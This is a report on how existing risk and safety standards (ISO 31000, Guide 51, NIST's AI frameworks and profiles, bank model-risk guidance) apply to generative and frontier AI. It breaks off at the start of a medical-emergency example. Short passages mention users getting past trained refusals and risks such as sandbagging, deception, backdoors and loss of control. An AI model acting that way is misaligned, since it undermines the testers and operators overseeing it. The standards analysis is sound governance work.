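# Applying existing safety and risk standards to generative AI and frontier models

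## What safety and risk standards require, and what a frontier model is

Safety and risk standards are documents from recognised bodies that set out how to make a product, run a process or manage an organisation so that the chance of harm or loss stays within limits. Most are voluntary unless a law or contract relies on them. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write many of them, often jointly. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, publishes risk frameworks and security catalogues, and regulators issue guidance for the industries they supervise.

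Committees wrote most of these standards for products with a known use, a stable design and a record of past failures. AI models that write code, answer medical questions and carry out errands on a computer fit that description poorly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that even AI-specific risk standards mostly address narrow systems, which do one kind of task, because they largely predate general-purpose models.

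### Kinds of standard

The broadest documents describe a risk process that any organisation can apply to any decision. ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), offers guidelines on "managing risk faced by organizations" and is not specific to any industry. A hospital can use it to plan for staff shortages, and a shipping firm can use it to plan for currency swings. ISO has marked the 2018 edition for revision.

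AI risk guidance applies that general process to AI. ISO/IEC 23894 does so internationally. In the United States, the main example is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary framework for organisations in every sector. It groups the work under the functions Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. NIST's web page for the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework*, also lists a 2024 profile for generative AI. On December 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment. The draft keeps the four functions but is renamed the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, where SI stands for "super intelligence".

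Product safety standards concern the product and the people near it. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), or Guide 51, gives the committees that write these standards a common vocabulary and procedure. For some standards, the committee has already assessed specific, known hazards, and the manufacturer follows the result. Others, such as ISO 14971 for medical devices, leave the manufacturer to find and assess the hazards.

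A management system standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 applies to the organisation, not to the product's performance. It covers how a company sets its AI policies, assigns duties, checks results and corrects its mistakes. arc42's *NIST AI RMF*, a reference page for software architects, describes the standard as complementary to the NIST framework, with ISO/IEC 42001 providing a certifiable management system and NIST providing a risk process.

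A control is any measure that maintains or modifies risk, and security engineers work from catalogues of controls. The best-known catalogue, NIST's Special Publication 800-53, lists controls for information systems, such as limits on who can log in, records of what users did and plans for responding to a breach. An organisation selects the controls that suit its system.

Supervisory guidance describes what a regulator regards as sound practice for firms in one industry. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a letter the US central bank issued with two other bank regulators, replaced guidance from 2011 and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. In this guidance, a "model" is a quantitative method that turns input data into estimates, such as how likely a borrower is to default, and "model risk" is the potential for adverse financial consequences.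 The text accompanying the letter, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, sets no enforceable requirements. A footnote excludes generative AI, and "agentic" AI that acts with some independence, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", so banks have to work out suitable controls for those systems themselves.

### Two definitions of risk

These documents do not all define "risk" the same way. ISO 31000 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". An effect is any deviation from what the organisation expected, whether good, bad or both, so the chance that a product will sell twice as well as planned is a risk. ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines risk as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that ...", where harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. This definition excludes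 good outcomes and does not refer to the manufacturer's objectives.

The choice of definition affects whose losses count. Suppose a criminal uses an AI assistant to write malicious software, the software shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. Under Guide 51, the death is a harm regardless of how it affects the developer. Under ISO 31000, the developer considers effects on its own objectives, which might be revenue, reputation and avoiding lawsuits. The death counts in its own right only if the developer has chosen to make public safety one of those objectives, as many companies would.

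Ziosi and colleagues take the sequence of steps from ISO 31000 but give Guide 51 priority on content, because for frontier AI they put protecting human life first. They also replace ISO's term "risk treatment" with "risk mitigation", because treatment includes transferring a risk, for example by buying insurance, or accepting it, and neither makes people safer.

Guide 51 is also narrower because its definition of harm leaves out libel, biased hiring decisions and leaks of private data, unless they damage someone's health or property. The definition of risk in NIST's 2023 framework falls between the two. Like Guide 51, it combines an event's probability with the size of its consequences, but it allows for good consequences and extends harm to groups, communities and society, including threats to civil liberties. A developer that reports having "assessed the risks" of a model may therefore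 have done any of several different things.

### The risk management process

Most of the documents describe the same sequence of steps in different words. Ziosi and colleagues list planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation, with monitoring, consultation and record-keeping done alongside them. Each can be illustrated with an electric kettle.

The manufacturer first sets the scope, which covers what the product is, who will use it, where and for what. A kettle is intended for boiling water, and its likely users include children and people with a weak grip. The manufacturer also has to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which ISO/IEC define as use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". For example, people overfill kettles, switch them on empty and heat milk in them. At this stage the manufacturer also sets its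 risk criteria, which it will later use to judge whether a risk is acceptable. Setting them in advance makes it harder to adjust them to fit the result. NIST prescribes no level of acceptable risk for AI and leaves organisations to define one where laws and sector rules do not. It adds that a risk management framework may be "not yet readily applicable" in some settings while such questions remain unresolved.

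The manufacturer next identifies hazards, which are potential sources of harm. A kettle has at least two, scalding water and mains electricity. The manufacturer looks for events that could cause either one to injure someone, such as a child pulling the cord, at every stage of the product's life from installation to disposal.

In the analysis, the manufacturer estimates how severe and how probable each harm would be. ISO/IEC Guide 51 breaks the probability into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the kettle, these are how often a child is within reach, how often the kettle tips over, and whether the child can get out of the way. Guide 51 defines risk as a "combination" of probability and severity but gives no formula. Multiplying the two is common, but a grid of categories would also satisfy the definition.

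In the evaluation step, the manufacturer compares the estimate with the criteria and can also compare the kettle with similar products. The aim is a tolerable level of risk, which depends on the current values of society. Some risk always remains, and ISO/IEC call it a misunderstanding to think that "safe" means protected from all hazards.

If the risk is too high, the manufacturer reduces it in a fixed order of priority. Inherently safe design comes first, such as a low, broad body that is hard to knock over. Guards and protective devices come second, such as a locking lid or a switch that cuts the power when the kettle boils dry. Information for users, such as a warning label, comes last and cannot substitute for the other two. Design comes first because measures inherent in the product tend to keep working, whereas guards fail or people bypass them, and people ignore instructions. The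 manufacturer then assesses the risk again and checks that these measures have not created another intolerable risk. For example, a lid that locks too stiffly might lead someone with weak hands to spill the water while opening it.

The manufacturer starts monitoring the product once it is sold. Reports of burns may reveal a hazard that the designers missed, and a cheaper cut-off switch may make it hard to justify a risk that was considered tolerable a year earlier. In either case, the manufacturer returns to the earlier steps.

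### Generative, general-purpose and frontier

Three terms for AI overlap in ordinary use, but their differences affect which standards fit. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), a draft amendment to the international AI vocabulary, defines a generative AI system as an "AI system based on techniques and models that aim to generate new content". The content can be text, audio, code, video or images. This definition classifies systems by the kind of output they generate, regardless of how capable they are.

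A general-purpose model is an AI model that can perform many tasks and that companies can build into many products. The nearest term in the draft is "foundation model", a model that "can be used for or readily adapted to a wide range of tasks". ISO/IEC note that a foundation model can be used in applications that don't involve generative AI. For example, a bank might use one only to sort incoming letters by topic.

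A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability available. Some writers, such as Ziosi and colleagues, treat "frontier" and "general-purpose" as a single category of AI that can perform a variety of tasks because it has learned patterns from large amounts of data. That description would include a modest language model running on a phone. Distinguishing the terms is useful because some of the most severe risks depend on what a model can do. However, frontier status is relative, so a model can lose it when a competitor releases a stronger one, even though its abilities and any dangers that come with them have not changed.

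A furniture shop might train an image generator to draw its sofas in different fabrics. The system is generative because each picture is new, but it can do nothing else, so it is not general-purpose and cannot be a frontier model. The shop knows what the system is for and could list most of the ways it might go wrong, so an ordinary risk process would probably suit it quite well. A language model that runs on a phone is generative and general-purpose, but far from the frontier.

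Several developers of frontier models have published their own policies, called frontier safety frameworks, for assessing and reducing severe risks from their most capable models. Many of these frameworks use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model requires specified safeguards.

### Testing whether a requirement transfers

A requirement in a standard works only if certain assumptions about the product hold, and the drafters often had no reason to write those assumptions down. To find out whether a requirement suits a frontier model, one can state the requirement and the assumption it depends on, then check whether the model satisfies that assumption. If it does, the requirement transfers as written. If the assumption holds only in part, but a modified requirement would still serve its purpose, the requirement transfers with changes. Otherwise it does not transfer.

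Every developer could ignore a requirement even if it transfers well to frontier models. Ziosi and colleagues sort the field's open problems by whether they reflect a lack of scientific consensus, a conflict with established risk frameworks, or poor implementation of what people already agree on.

Under Guide 51, standards should include guidance on documenting the outcome of a risk assessment. This requirement applies as written to a general-purpose assistant, just as it does to a kettle, because it assumes only that somebody carried out an assessment and can write down the result.

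Intended use is harder to apply. ISO/IEC define it as "use in accordance with information provided with a product or system" or, where there is no such information, with generally understood patterns of usage. The bank regulators likewise expect model development to begin with a clear statement of purpose. Both rely on a purpose narrow enough to examine. A kettle's instructions cover boiling water, but an AI assistant's documentation may list writing, programming, study and planning, and its users will find other purposes after release. NIST acknowledged in 2023 that developers of AI systems "often will not have information about how the system may be used". A developer can still examine what the model can do and the broad kinds of use that follow, so the requirement appears to transfer with changes.

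The same Federal Reserve guidance for banks describes a requirement that largely does not transfer to generative AI. In outcomes analysis, a bank compares a model's outputs with what later happened. This works for a model that estimates defaults, because borrowers eventually either repay or fail to. It does not work for open-ended writing, such as a condolence letter drafted by an assistant, because no later event shows that the letter was correct. It would work for the same assistant if the bank asked it to forecast defaults, so whether a requirement transfers can depend on the use as well as the model.

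The order of priority for reducing risk is a less obvious case, because it assumes that a designer can tell which measures are part of the product's basic design and which are guards. The difference is clear with a kettle. With an assistant, leaving dangerous material out of the training data looks like inherently safe design, a filter on the model's answers is a guard, and a usage policy is information for users. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests is harder to classify. The refusals are part of the model, as a broad base is part of a kettle, but users have repeatedly found wordings that get past them, so they fail the way a guard does. Even leaving out dangerous material may not remain effective if the assistant can search the web. The order of priority still makes sense for such a product, but a developer has to show by testing how durable each measure is, whereas a kettle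 designer can mostly judge that from the drawing.

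## How existing standards have been extended to generative AI

Most extensions of existing standards to generative AI keep the original text and add to it. A profile takes items from a general framework and adds new actions to them. An amendment can add terms to an existing vocabulary. A technical specification, which ISO and IEC use for subjects still under development, can supply detail that a general standard lacks. NIST's control overlays adapt the controls in its security catalogue to AI systems.

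Organisations that use these methods assume that the original requirement still works and mainly needs more detail. The US bank regulators and several developers of frontier models have decided otherwise. The regulators excluded generative AI from their guidance on model risk, and the developers wrote their own safety frameworks from scratch.

### NIST's generative AI profile

The main US example is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, usually known by its number, AI 600-1. NIST published it in July 2024 as a voluntary companion to the 2023 framework, which divides four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage) into categories and subcategories. Each subcategory describes a result that an organisation should achieve. For example, an organisation satisfies Govern 1.1 when it understands, manages and documents its legal duties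 concerning AI.

NIST calls its generative AI profile "cross-sectoral" because companies in many industries may use the same language model. The profile is mainly about generative foundation models, so a furniture shop's tool for generating pictures of sofas is a borderline case.

The profile begins with twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. The right-hand column shows one possible way to group them, taken from a footnote in the profile.

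| Risk | What it covers | NIST's possible grouping |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons | Misuse |
| Confabulation | False content that a model presents confidently, often called hallucination | Technical |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, and advice to commit crimes or self-harm | Technical |
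| Data privacy | Leaks of personal data, and inferences about people from scattered information | Technical, misuse and societal |
| Environmental impacts | Effects of the computing power that training and running models require | Societal |
| Harmful bias or homogenisation | Discrimination, uneven performance between groups or languages, and outputs that are too alike | Technical |
| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance on AI, emotional entanglement with it, or unwarranted aversion to it | Misuse |
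| Information integrity | False or misleading content at large scale, whether deliberate or accidental | Misuse |
| Information security | Help for hackers, and new ways to attack the AI systems themselves | Misuse |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works and exposure of trade secrets | Societal |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Child sexual abuse material and intimate images of adults without their consent | Misuse |
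| Value chain and component integration | Data, models and software from third parties that nobody has vetted or can trace | Technical |

The grouping is loose, since a nurse who too readily trusts a chatbot's dosage advice is over-relying on it but is hardly misusing it in the malicious sense the footnote suggests.

The list also names risks inconsistently. Some are named after an outcome, such as confabulation, some after something that can be harmed, such as privacy, and some after a place where a problem may begin, such as the value chain. ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, and under that definition several of the twelve are closer to hazards than to risks. The list has no scale for probability or severity, so an organisation can use it as a checklist but still has to do the risk analysis.

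NIST did comment on likelihood in the case of weapons, citing research in which language models gave little more help with planning a biological attack than a search engine did. That research tested models from 2024 or earlier, so it is a poor guide to current ones. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft that NIST opened for comment in November 2026, is about how to measure uplift, the improvement in what people can do when they have a model's help.

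A more serious limit for frontier models is that NIST included only risks that had evidence in 2024 and left out "speculative risks" from more advanced, future systems. That was sensible for a document about products already in use, but today's frontier models are the future systems NIST set aside. None of the twelve categories specifically covers a model that hides its abilities from testers or escapes its operators' control.

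### Tracing one item

The rest of the profile lists NIST's suggested actions under the framework's subcategories. Each action has a code and tags for the relevant risks. In GV-1.3-003, for example, "GV" means Govern, "1.3" is the subcategory and "003" marks the third action under it.

To satisfy the original Govern 1.3, an organisation needs processes for deciding how much risk management a system requires, given the organisation's risk tolerance. A retailer might decide that its spam filter needs a brief annual check and its credit-approval system needs a full review. The item applies to both systems and does not mention their capabilities.

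NIST's Generative AI Profile repeats Govern 1.3 from the AI Risk Management Framework and lists seven actions beneath it. One of them, GV-1.3-003, calls for an organisation to write a test plan and a response policy "before developing highly capable models", then test periodically for dangerous capabilities involving cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The profile tags this action with two risks, "CBRN Information or Capabilities" and "Information Security".

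This action is a real adaptation because the developer of a general-purpose model starts from what the model might be able to do, and plans before it exists, whereas the retailer can start from what the spam filter is for. Two neighbouring actions go further. GV-1.3-002 is to set minimum thresholds for approving deployment, and GV-1.3-007 is to plan how to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk. Tests, thresholds and plans to halt are also the main parts of many frontier safety frameworks.

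However, NIST's GV-1.3-003 does not specify which models are "highly capable", how often "periodically" means, or which result should lead to which response. A developer that gives a model a short quiz once a year and one that spends months on laboratory studies could both report that they had followed it.

The wording is also ambiguous about who might do harm. The test is whether "the model may misuse" dangerous information or capabilities, but NIST describes the CBRN risk in terms of malicious people using the model. Measuring how much a model helps an attacker requires a different experiment from checking whether the model would attack something on its own, so a developer has to decide whether to run one or both.

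Other actions vary in how much they add. Govern 1.7 covers retiring AI systems safely, and NIST adds that an organisation should consider users' "emotional entanglement" with the system. This is more relevant to a companion chatbot, which some users would miss, than to a credit-scoring program, which few people would. Govern 1.6 covers keeping an inventory of AI systems. NIST suggests recording the underlying foundation model and its version, which helps a company whose supplier updates the model behind a product. GV-1.1-001, which calls for aligning generative AI with applicable laws, adds little to Govern 1.1 except a few examples of those laws.

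Many actions suit only some organisations. A hospital that licenses a finished chatbot cannot write a test plan before the model is developed. NIST labels each subcategory with relevant tasks, such as AI development or AI deployment, but does not label individual actions. The only label for Govern 1.3 is "Governance and Oversight", so the hospital has to work out which of the subcategory's seven actions apply.

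Some subcategories have no new actions. NIST's public working group concentrated on governance, testing before deployment, incident disclosure, and content provenance (records of where content came from). NIST has said it may add the missing subcategories later, and the actions in the general framework already apply to generative AI. The omissions therefore don't mean that NIST found these subcategories unsuitable for generative AI, and the profile provides no evidence about which parts of the framework fail to transfer.

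### The revision of the framework

The profile depends on the text and numbering of the 2023 framework, which NIST is now revising. According to NIST, the White House instructed it in the July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. Those subjects overlap with three of the profile's twelve risks: information integrity, environmental impacts, and harmful bias. If NIST applies the same policy to the profile, it may have to reword or drop some of its material on those risks.

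In June 2026, NIST's framework page still listed AI 600-1 and described version 1.0 of the framework as under revision. It also linked to an April 2026 concept note for another profile, which will cover AI in critical infrastructure. NIST released version 2.0 of the framework in December, but only as a draft, so version 1.0 remains the latest final edition. The action codes in AI 600-1 refer to the framework's subcategories, so any change to those subcategories in version 2.0 would also affect AI 600-1.

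NIST went straight from version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) to a draft of version 2.0, and in October 2026 it still called AI 800-1, its guidance on the misuse of foundation models, a draft. Some vendors' websites wrongly report an "AI RMF 1.1" and a final version of AI 800-1. US agencies, including NIST and the bank regulator OCC (2026), now write "super intelligence" for AI. The White House (2026) used the term in the title of an executive order on September 29.

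### The Berkeley profile for frontier developers

Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, adapted the same framework for a narrower audience, developers of large, state-of-the-art models. The group, based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, released version 1.0 in 2023, before NIST had a generative AI profile, and added some of NIST's actions to version 1.1 in January 2025. The profile also builds on ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on AI risk.

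Barrett and colleagues treat all areas of the NIST framework as at least partly applicable to general-purpose models, and they provide guidance under each of its 19 categories. This is weak evidence that the framework transfers well, because the categories are very broad. Map 5, for instance, is about describing a system's effects on people, organisations and society, which would apply to almost any technology. Whether a requirement works depends more on the detail beneath the category heading.

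The profile identifies nine high-priority steps, which Barrett and colleagues regard as the minimum for anyone using it:

- Take responsibility for the risk assessment and management tasks that the organisation is well placed to do, or much better placed to do than others in the value chain (Govern 2.1).
- Identify reasonably foreseeable uses, misuses and abuses of the model, and their possible effects (Map 1.1).
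- Set thresholds that prevent unacceptable risks (Map 1.5).
- Work out whether the model could lead to significant, severe or catastrophic harm (Map 5.1).
- Use red teams, which attack a system to expose its weaknesses, to search for dangerous capabilities and vulnerabilities (Measure 1.1).
- Track important risks even if nobody can measure them yet (Measure 1.1 and 3.2).
- Apply controls throughout the model's life, such as independent audits, gradual increases in scale and staged release (Manage 1.3, 2.3 and 2.4).
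- Report risk factors to those who need them, such as regulators, users and companies that build on the model (Govern 4.2).
- Update all of these steps before deciding whether to go ahead with a major stage of development or deployment (Manage 1.1).

The last step builds on Manage 1.1 in the original framework, under which an organisation decides whether a system achieves its intended purposes and whether work on it should proceed. A general-purpose model can perform its intended tasks very well and still be too dangerous to release. Barrett and colleagues tie the decision to the other eight steps, so the developer has to consider misuse and severe harm as well as performance. The decision also comes up before major investments in development, when stopping is likely to be cheaper than just before a launch.

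The NIST framework already recommends that development and deployment stop safely when a system presents unacceptable risk. Barrett and colleagues cite that passage as an example for Map 1.5 and make setting thresholds part of their minimum, but they let each developer choose its own thresholds.

The two profiles extend Govern 2.1 in different ways. The original item calls for roles, responsibilities and lines of communication to be clear to everyone within an organisation. NIST's additions mostly concern that organisation's own procedures, such as training its incident responders, involving national security professionals where necessary and protecting whistleblowers. The Berkeley profile, by Barrett and colleagues, extends the item to the division of work between organisations. For example, a start-up that builds a tutoring app on another company's model knows its pupils and can check whether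 the app suits children. The model's developer is far better able to find out whether the model can help with a cyberattack, so under the Berkeley profile the developer should do that assessment.

This change addresses the original item's assumption that one organisation can see and control most of the system, which is often untrue for general-purpose models. It does not settle every case, because two companies may each believe the other is better placed to act, and a voluntary profile has no means of resolving the dispute.

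Barrett and colleagues also cover several risks that NIST's twelve categories omit or barely touch. Version 1.1 expands on "sandbagging", where a model performs below its real ability during a test of dangerous capabilities. It also expands on manipulation and deception, and on situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. It adds the risk that developers cannot remove a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. The list of severe harms includes loss of understanding and control of an AI system in the real world.

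NIST left speculative risks for later editions of its profile, while in the Berkeley profile, Barrett and colleagues want developers to track important risks before anyone can measure them. The Berkeley approach is arguably closer to the parent framework, in which Measure 1.1 includes documenting risks that an organisation cannot measure and Measure 3.2 covers tracking risks when measurement methods are unavailable. The Berkeley approach is also safer for a frontier developer, because a new model may be the first in which a problem appears, but staff may spend time on risks that never materialise.

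Version 1.1 also contains more technical guidance for developers, including resources on auditing training data and protecting model weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's outputs. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Barrett and colleagues left agentic AI for future versions.

AI 600-1 is often more practical for a company that only deploys a model. NIST suggests keeping a list of approved suppliers, putting security and quality requirements into contracts, and planning for failures in third-party systems. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their Berkeley profile lacks some of the guidance needed for applications in particular industries. A bank that licenses an assistant would probably start with NIST's profile and use the Berkeley profile to question its supplier. A frontier developer would get more from the Berkeley profile,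 partly because its nine steps give the developer a starting point.

### ISO/IEC's work on generative AI

ISO and IEC are writing a separate technical specification for generative AI, ISO/IEC TS 25568. The proposal, ISO/IEC's *Information technology -- Artificial Intelligence -- Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), went to members of the responsible committee in October 2024. The planned scope covers the objectives of generative AI systems, the sources of risk throughout their life, the stakeholders who face those risks, and guidance on analysing and treating them.

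The proposal justifies the project by pointing to gaps in two existing standards. ISO/IEC 23894 describes a process for managing AI risk but does not list objectives or risk sources specific to generative AI. It also lacks detail on expected consequences and the factors that affect likelihood. ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard, contains controls for AI systems in general but none for risks particular to generative AI.

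Without this detail, a company following a general process knows that it should estimate how likely a chatbot is to reveal personal data, but still has to decide what to look at. A more specific document could list the facts to check, such as whether the training data included private records and whether the public can query the model without limit. The estimate would still be a judgement, but two assessors would be more likely to consider the same facts.

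Another gap, according to the proposal, is that no existing standard identifies who should address each risk of generative AI, and it is inefficient to assign a risk to organisations that cannot control it. Barrett and colleagues' version of Govern 2.1 responds to the same problem. NIST has also met it in incident response. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users among the matters that need clarifying.

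The proposal also explains what the committee thinks is new about the technology. Developers can adapt a foundation model cheaply and then use it widely. Its outputs are convincing, and they vary more because of how the model generates text. NIST's list also includes many of the resulting risks, such as false content, leaks of sensitive information, copyright infringement and help for people seeking dangerous knowledge.

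Unlike NIST, the proposal pairs many of these risks with a benefit. For example, easy access to knowledge might help a malicious user, but it also makes researchers more productive. This fits the ISO 31000 definition of risk, which covers both good and bad effects on objectives. Pairing risks with benefits could make the specification less useful for severe risks, because a developer might treat faster research as making up for a greater chance of mass casualties. Whether this happens depends largely on which objectives the final text lists and whether it gives public safety priority among them.

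In June 2026, ISO listed the project at stage 30.20, at which committee members study a draft before the approval and publication stages. The dates in the original proposal run to January 2027, more than two years after the committee received it. Frontier developers may release several generations of models in that time, so the specification will need to avoid depending on what any one generation can do.

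TS 25568 takes its definition of generative AI from an amendment to ISO/IEC 22989, the 2022 international AI vocabulary. The amendment, which was still a draft in 2025, defines generative AI by its creation of new content. A specification limited to generative AI might therefore not cover a foundation model that a bank uses only to sort letters, even though some risks, such as a flaw in the training data, could affect the model whether it is sorting text or writing it.

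### Frameworks written from scratch

AI developers designed frontier safety frameworks around their models. They were concerned about a few severe risks and needed rules for deciding when a model required stronger safeguards. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, governments and companies recognised the importance of such frameworks in a set of commitments on frontier AI safety.

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compares the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta with international standards, mainly ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and Guide 51, along with ISO 14971 for medical devices. The Oxford-led group chose these companies because their frameworks were among the longest established, and did not rate the frameworks' quality.

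The comparison found that the companies are more specific than ISO standards about what should prompt action. ISO standards tell an organisation to set risk criteria but do not supply any for frontier AI. The companies turn their criteria into thresholds, many based on capabilities that engineers can test for. These give staff a clearer instruction than a general duty to manage risk.

However, the companies often do not explain why they put a threshold where they did or how it relates to the severity and likelihood of harm. Suppose a company sets one threshold for help with biological weapons and another for help with cyberattacks, and a model reaches both. The results do not show which ability poses the greater risk, because that also depends on how many people would try to misuse each one, what else they would need and how much damage they could do. Ziosi and colleagues recommend linking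 thresholds explicitly to severity and likelihood so that people can compare them.

The standards also require a wider search for hazards than the company frameworks, which start from a short list of severe risks chosen in advance. A short list focuses effort on dangers that experts already take seriously, but a company could follow its framework carefully and still miss a harm that is not on the list. Ziosi and colleagues want developers to explain how they would find new risks and what would bring a risk within the framework's scope.

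The companies go further than the standards on incident reporting and outside testing. Some of their frameworks include ways to report serious incidents, which ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and Guide 51 do not explicitly address. Some also provide for outsiders to test a model or its safeguards, which the standards rarely mention. Both measures are useful when a technology's failures are hard to predict, because an incident or an outside tester may reveal something the developer overlooked. However, the companies decide for themselves how much to disclose, and they differ on when they consult outsiders.

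ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 make top management accountable for managing risk and have separate oversight bodies supervise it. AI companies' frameworks are more concrete and tend to name a particular person or group. Anthropic's framework in 2025 required its Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive to decide whether certain measures were sufficient, and OpenAI gave an oversight role to a committee of its board. But most frameworks do not clearly commit the company to providing enough staff and money. The standards stress these resources, and a named officer may have little power to act without them. The standards offer little advice, however, on how duties should differ between a company that mainly makes frontier AI and one that sells many other products.

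Companies can revise their frameworks quickly, and most frameworks include a section on updates, but a quick revision can weaken a policy as easily as strengthen it. Standards are slower to change. ISO reviews its standards every five years, and IEC's review periods range from three to twelve years. The standards call for organisations to keep improving the suitability, adequacy and effectiveness of their risk management, and Ziosi and colleagues want company frameworks to show how they will achieve this.

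The comparison is good evidence of what the documents contain, but it does not show how well either approach reduces harm. It examines written policies, which companies might not follow. Its case for the standards rests partly on their decades of use in fields such as aviation and medical devices, where engineers have failure records that frontier developers lack. Several contributors work for organisations that develop or promote standards, which may have made them more optimistic about combining the two approaches.

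Even so, the recommended combination of capability thresholds and risk assessment seems workable, and parts of it already exist in the Berkeley profile and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A developer could keep a capability threshold for cyberattacks and begin a full assessment when a model reaches it. The developer would then estimate who might use the capability, how often they would succeed and how much damage would remain possible after safeguards. These estimates would help it choose between releasing the model, strengthening the safeguards and stopping.

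## Intended use and the boundary of the system

A risk assessment starts with its scope, which includes the product's intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. An assessment of software also needs to clearly define the software's operating conditions and system boundary. Operating conditions are the circumstances in which a product should work properly, such as the weather for a self-driving car or the age and language of a chatbot's users. The system boundary separates what the assessment covers from what it treats as surroundings. For example, a hospital assessing a chatbot has to decide whether the system includes the patient records the chatbot reads and the nurse who checks its answers.

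### What later steps take from the scope

Engineers of self-driving vehicles write down the operating conditions as an operational design domain (ODD). *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (Ryan and McDermid, 2024) explains that this description shapes data collection, testing, validation, verification and deployment. For example, engineers designing a steering system for motorways in dry weather might train it on motorway images, test it on motorways and add a monitor that returns control to the driver when it rains. If the carmaker later allows the system on city streets, the engineers have to revisit all of that work. Aircraft engineers can use an ODD in a similar way. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) describes how the data a system may receive in flight help to determine the model's requirements,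 the assurance work it needs and the design of the surrounding system.

The risk estimate also depends on the scope. How often people are exposed to a hazard depends on who uses the product and for what, and the harm from a mistake depends on the setting. Inventing a fact does no damage in a short story but could kill someone if the fact is a drug dose.

The description of a system's intended use is rarely complete, even when its purpose is narrow. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), at the German Aerospace Center, call defining an operational design domain (ODD) for complex real-world systems "extremely challenging" and note that the result often has gaps. Frontier models are even harder to describe, because what they can do varies with the user's wording, the connected tools and the surrounding software. Ziosi and colleagues say that most organisations do not systematically list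 the ways people might misuse their AI systems.

### The bounded-context argument

Some safety engineers doubt that anyone can certify a general-purpose model as safe. They argue that safety is a property of a system in a particular context, and that a general-purpose model has no bounded context, so a certifier has nothing definite to certify.

Khlaaf (2023) makes a version of this argument in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a position paper for the security company Trail of Bits. Khlaaf argues that evaluating the risk and safety of general models is "intractable" without a defined operating envelope, because they have so many applications and each brings its own risks. The paper compares this with aviation, where authorities approve a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements. No equivalent procedure exists for approving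 a generic vehicle in every setting.

Khlaaf recommends a separate risk assessment for each intended use, rather than concluding that certification is impossible. Each assessment would be based on an operational design domain (ODD) adapted to AI, which covers the application, the people involved, the routes by which the system could cause harm or come under attack, the protected characteristics of those affected, and the organisation's assets. Someone assessing a model for use in a law firm would go through these categories for legal work, then start again if the firm wanted to use the model for hiring.

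The first premise is partly right. A model's answers cause harm through what people or machines do with them, so the size of a risk depends on context. However, some hazards are present in almost every product that uses a model. If a model can give useful help with building a biological weapon, then a tutoring app, coding tool or customer-service bot built on it can too, unless something in the product blocks it. Barrett and colleagues therefore expect developers to identify foreseeable misuses of the model itself, including help with weapons, without waiting to learn which products will contain it.

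A certifier could therefore examine at least some hazards at the level of the model. A good result would support only a limited claim, such as "this model gives novices little help with these weapons", and would not show that the model was safe for triage in a hospital. The risk would also depend on access, since a company can filter the answers of a model it hosts but has much less control once people have downloaded the weights.

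Malicious use also makes it difficult to assess a system by its intended use. A car may leave its operational design domain by accident, as when a sudden storm hits, but a criminal may deliberately look for a way around an AI system's limits. A developer that assesses only the uses it intends will therefore miss some of the worst cases.

The second premise depends on how a company offers its model. A usage policy that forbids medical advice sets a formal boundary, but the company can usually suspend people only after they have broken it. Access tiers go further by limiting who can use a capability. A developer might offer full help with virology only to laboratories whose identity it has checked, though those laboratories could still ask about other subjects. Product design sets the firmest boundary. An app that lets people select a paragraph and press "shorten" has a much narrower context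 than one with an empty text box, even if both run the same model.

Companies can limit a product that contains a general-purpose model to a defined use, and regulators can assess that product. *Blocking the Reflection*, an article on digital models of mental health patients, reports that Prof. Valmed, a language-model system for decisions about individual patients, had medical device status in the European Union by January 2026. That status applies to the product and does not extend to every other use of the underlying model.

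The argument holds against a general safety certificate for a model, but not against certifying a product for a stated use or testing a model for a named hazard. The practical difficulty is keeping a product within its stated use when the model inside it can do much more.

### A writing assistant in a medical emergency

Suppose a company sells a writing assistant built on another firm's general-purpose model. Its advertisements show people drafting letters and reports. A user types that her father's lips are swelling after a wasp sting and he is struggling to breathe, and asks what to do.

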